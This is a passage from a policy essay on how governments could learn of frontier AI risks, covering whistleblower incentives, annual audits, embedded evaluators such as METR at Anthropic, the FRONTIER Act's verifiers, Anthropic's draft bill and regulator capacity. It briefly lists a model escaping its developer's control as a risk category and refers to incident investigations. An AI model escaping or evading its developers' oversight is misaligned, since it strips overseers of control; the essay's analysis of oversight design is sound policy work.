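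The risk of losing money can also deter insiders from reporting. Until May 2024, under OpenAI's exit agreements, departing staff could lose their vested shares if they refused to promise not to criticise the company. OpenAI dropped the terms after Vox reported on them, and said it had never taken back anyone's vested shares. California offers whistleblowers no reward to offset such a risk. SB 53 caps penalties at $1 million per violation, so even if the state copied the SEC's scheme and paid whistleblowers 30% of the penalty, they would receive at most $300,000 per violation, and some AI employees own shares worth many times that.

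Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objects that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance and that enforcement depends on media reports, whistleblowers' tips and the attorney general's suspicions. The FRONTIER Act would add systematic checks, but the summary from Rep. Trahan's office lists no whistleblower protections. An earlier federal draft included such protections for both employees and independent contractors, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act*.

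### Auditors and embedded evaluators

The yearly audits that Illinois' SB 315 requires from 2028 could uncover a developer's failure to file a required report, but possibly long afterwards. If a developer skipped a report in February 2028 and the auditor began work the following January, the state would learn of it almost a year late, by which time the company might have replaced the model several times. The prospect of discovery may still persuade developers to report on time.

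The U.S. House text of the FRONTIER Act includes annual audits of whether a large developer has followed its own safety framework. For the largest developers, it adds independent verification organisations that the Commerce Department would license. These verifiers would judge whether the framework and safeguards are adequate, including for internal use. They would report at least every six months and would have to describe any material limits on what they could see. The government and the company would receive each report at the same time, leaving the company less room to negotiate the wording.

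A verifier would also have to tell Commerce within seven days if "emergent model capabilities" or other new information led it to decide that its last favourable assessment was no longer valid. This is close to a reporting trigger for capability gains, and the developer could not avoid it by calling the gain immaterial. But Commerce would have 180 days after enactment to write the licensing rules, and developers would then have up to a year from the first suitable licence to hire a verifier. If Commerce and the developers used all the time allowed, the first verifier would start work no sooner than about 18 months after enactment.

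Anthropic and OpenAI promised in September 2026 to bring outside evaluators into their companies. In October, Anthropic gave six METR employees company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessment teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that Anthropic also encourages its staff to share information with the six as they would with colleagues. METR can therefore compare the company's records with what employees say.

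METR still can't see customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. The restriction on architecture may affect its ability to check compute, because the usual estimate of a run's training operations requires the model's parameter count, which is probably part of the architecture. METR might have to work from chip records instead. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, but it can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR may dispute in public. SecureBio, a nonprofit reviewing Anthropic's work on chemical and biological weapons risks, needs the company's approval to publish.

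Anthropic compares the arrangement to the examiners whom regulators place in large banks. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs replies that large banks get teams of examiners with decades of experience. He says six people would spend most of their capacity keeping up with Anthropic's documents. Unlike bank examiners, who work for a regulator, METR is there at Anthropic's invitation.

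Even evaluators with good access may not receive everything. The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* reports that METR and Redwood Research planned to spend two days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face attack but spent six, over three visits. They received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after pointing out gaps in the data. They stood by their findings and praised the access OpenAI eventually gave them. But they said that the risk of deterring developers from inviting outsiders after serious incidents had influenced how they drafted, edited and redacted their report.

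### Anthropic's draft bill

On 16 October 2026, Politico reported that Anthropic had privately given members of Congress a draft bill under which an outside evaluator's finding would trigger a duty to report. According to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would periodically review each developer and its models. An evaluator that found an "imminent enumerated risk" would have to tell the department within 72 hours of completing its assessment.

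Under California's law, the developer decides whether an event meets the statutory definition, so it can delay reporting. In Anthropic's draft, the evaluator would make that decision and file the report, so a developer that disagreed couldn't block it. Developers would still have to report major safety incidents themselves, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026).

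| | Company auditor under section 10A | Verifier under the FRONTIER Act | Evaluator under Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding that starts the duty | A serious illegal act that management has not dealt with | A favourable assessment no longer holds, or a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk | An imminent risk of a kind listed in the bill |
| Deadline | One business day for the board, then one for the auditor | Seven days, or 72 hours if the risk is imminent | 72 hours after completing the assessment |
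| What the government can do next | The SEC can investigate | Commerce can suspend or restrict the model | Commerce can ask a federal judge in Washington to halt it |

Developers could pay the evaluators a fee that does not depend on the result, but an evaluator who wants to be hired again would still have a reason to be lenient. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), Esther Duflo and colleagues tested a remedy in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories normally chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. For a random group of factories, the researchers assigned the auditors, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had others repeat some of the measurements. Those auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the standard. Commerce could likewise collect the fees and assign the evaluators itself, but few organisations can evaluate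 frontier models, so it might have little choice about whom to assign.

On CNA's account of the draft, an evaluator's 72 hours to report an imminent danger start only when its review ends. If it discovered the danger on 1 March, during a review that ended on 30 April, the report would be due on 3 May, 63 days after the discovery. The FRONTIER Act's 72 hours run from the verifier's determination, so the report would be due on 4 March if the evaluator reached its conclusion on the day of the discovery. An evaluator could also miss the danger altogether if the developer withheld the relevant records. A good law would require the evaluator to tell the government what it had asked for and not received.

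The required level of danger may be the biggest weakness. The government could block a model only if the model foreseeably threatened, in the near future, to kill or badly hurt over 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. If "enumerated risk" means the same in the reporting clause, an evaluator who found that an unreleased model could break into most company networks might still owe no report, because the weights were secure and no attack was imminent. Baker Botts notes that none of the incidents the labs recently disclosed caused over $1 billion in damage or widespread deaths.

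The three listed sources of risk also leave out automated AI research. Anthropic says the draft builds on its June framework, but Quartz (2026) reported that the framework had included AI-accelerated AI development as a fourth category. A lab might therefore not have to report a model that was rapidly improving its successor until the model created one of the three listed dangers. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the proposal "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

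Anthropic's draft would be useful in an emergency. To provide earlier warning, it would need a second, lower threshold, such as the FRONTIER Act's seven-day report when new capabilities invalidate an earlier assessment.

### Who reads the reports

An accurate report achieves little if the agency receiving it can't assess it. The analyst Harry Markopolos repeatedly warned the SEC that Bernard Madoff's investment business was a fraud, and explained why in a long memo in 2005. After Madoff confessed in December 2008, the SEC's inspector general found that its staff had examined him several times without ever checking his claimed trades against an independent party's records. An AI agency could make the same mistake if it asked a developer about its training runs but never contacted the cloud provider.

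In their November report for the Carnegie Endowment, Singer and colleagues describe California's approach as "trust but verify": companies manage the risks and disclose their evidence, and government bodies check their claims. They say California needs to strengthen its evaluation and assessment ecosystem and decide how to triage incident information. Qualified staff may be hard to find because developers want the same people. By the time the report appeared, one author had joined California's Office of Emergency Services, another had joined Anthropic, and an adviser had joined OpenAI.

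Institute for Security and Technology (2026) identifies a similar weakness in a proposed framework that would require a federal evaluation before release. CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, could not block a model, and a developer could release it without a completed evaluation if CAISI missed the deadline. The requirement would therefore bind developers only when CAISI had the capacity to finish its tests on time.

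The FRONTIER Act would give most of the work to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, who would write three sets of regulations within 180 days, license and supervise the verifiers, and review every incident and risk report that developers submitted. The bill creates the post in a single definition. The Secretary of Commerce would appoint the official, with no mention of Senate confirmation, and none of the summary's nine sections covers the office's staff or budget. The office could charge developers for the cost of running the register, but those fees would not fund the examination of incidents. The Great American AI Act, the earlier federal draft, would have given much of this work to CAISI, with $100 million a year for three years and special authority to pay technical experts more. Congress could still add similar provisions, but without them the office seems very unlikely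 to meet the 180-day deadline.

### Too many reports

Penalties for failing to report encourage companies to report anything that might count. Suppose five developers each file ten incident reports a week, or 2,600 a year in total. If each report takes two days to review, the regulator needs about 24 full-time reviewers. If reviewers instead spent half an hour on every report and a further two weeks on each of the most serious 5%, the regulator would need about seven.

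Tips from the public are even less predictable. The SEC received almost 25,000 whistleblower tips in fiscal 2024, and two people sent about 14,000 of them. The FRONTIER Act allows for this by requiring the Under Secretary to review every developer's report but letting the office decide whether to review reports from the public. An employee's tip could easily get lost among the public reports, so the office would need a separate channel for people who can show they work at a developer.

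Quick readings also miss things. The message board that OpenAI's staff noticed in May 2026 might well have ended up among the 95% of reports that nobody examined closely, since the company's own leaders did not learn about it either. The office should therefore keep the reports it sets aside in a searchable form. American banks and other financial businesses, such as casinos and money transmitters, filed about 4.6 million reports of suspicious activity in fiscal 2023. Officials could not study each one, but investigators can search them once they have a name.
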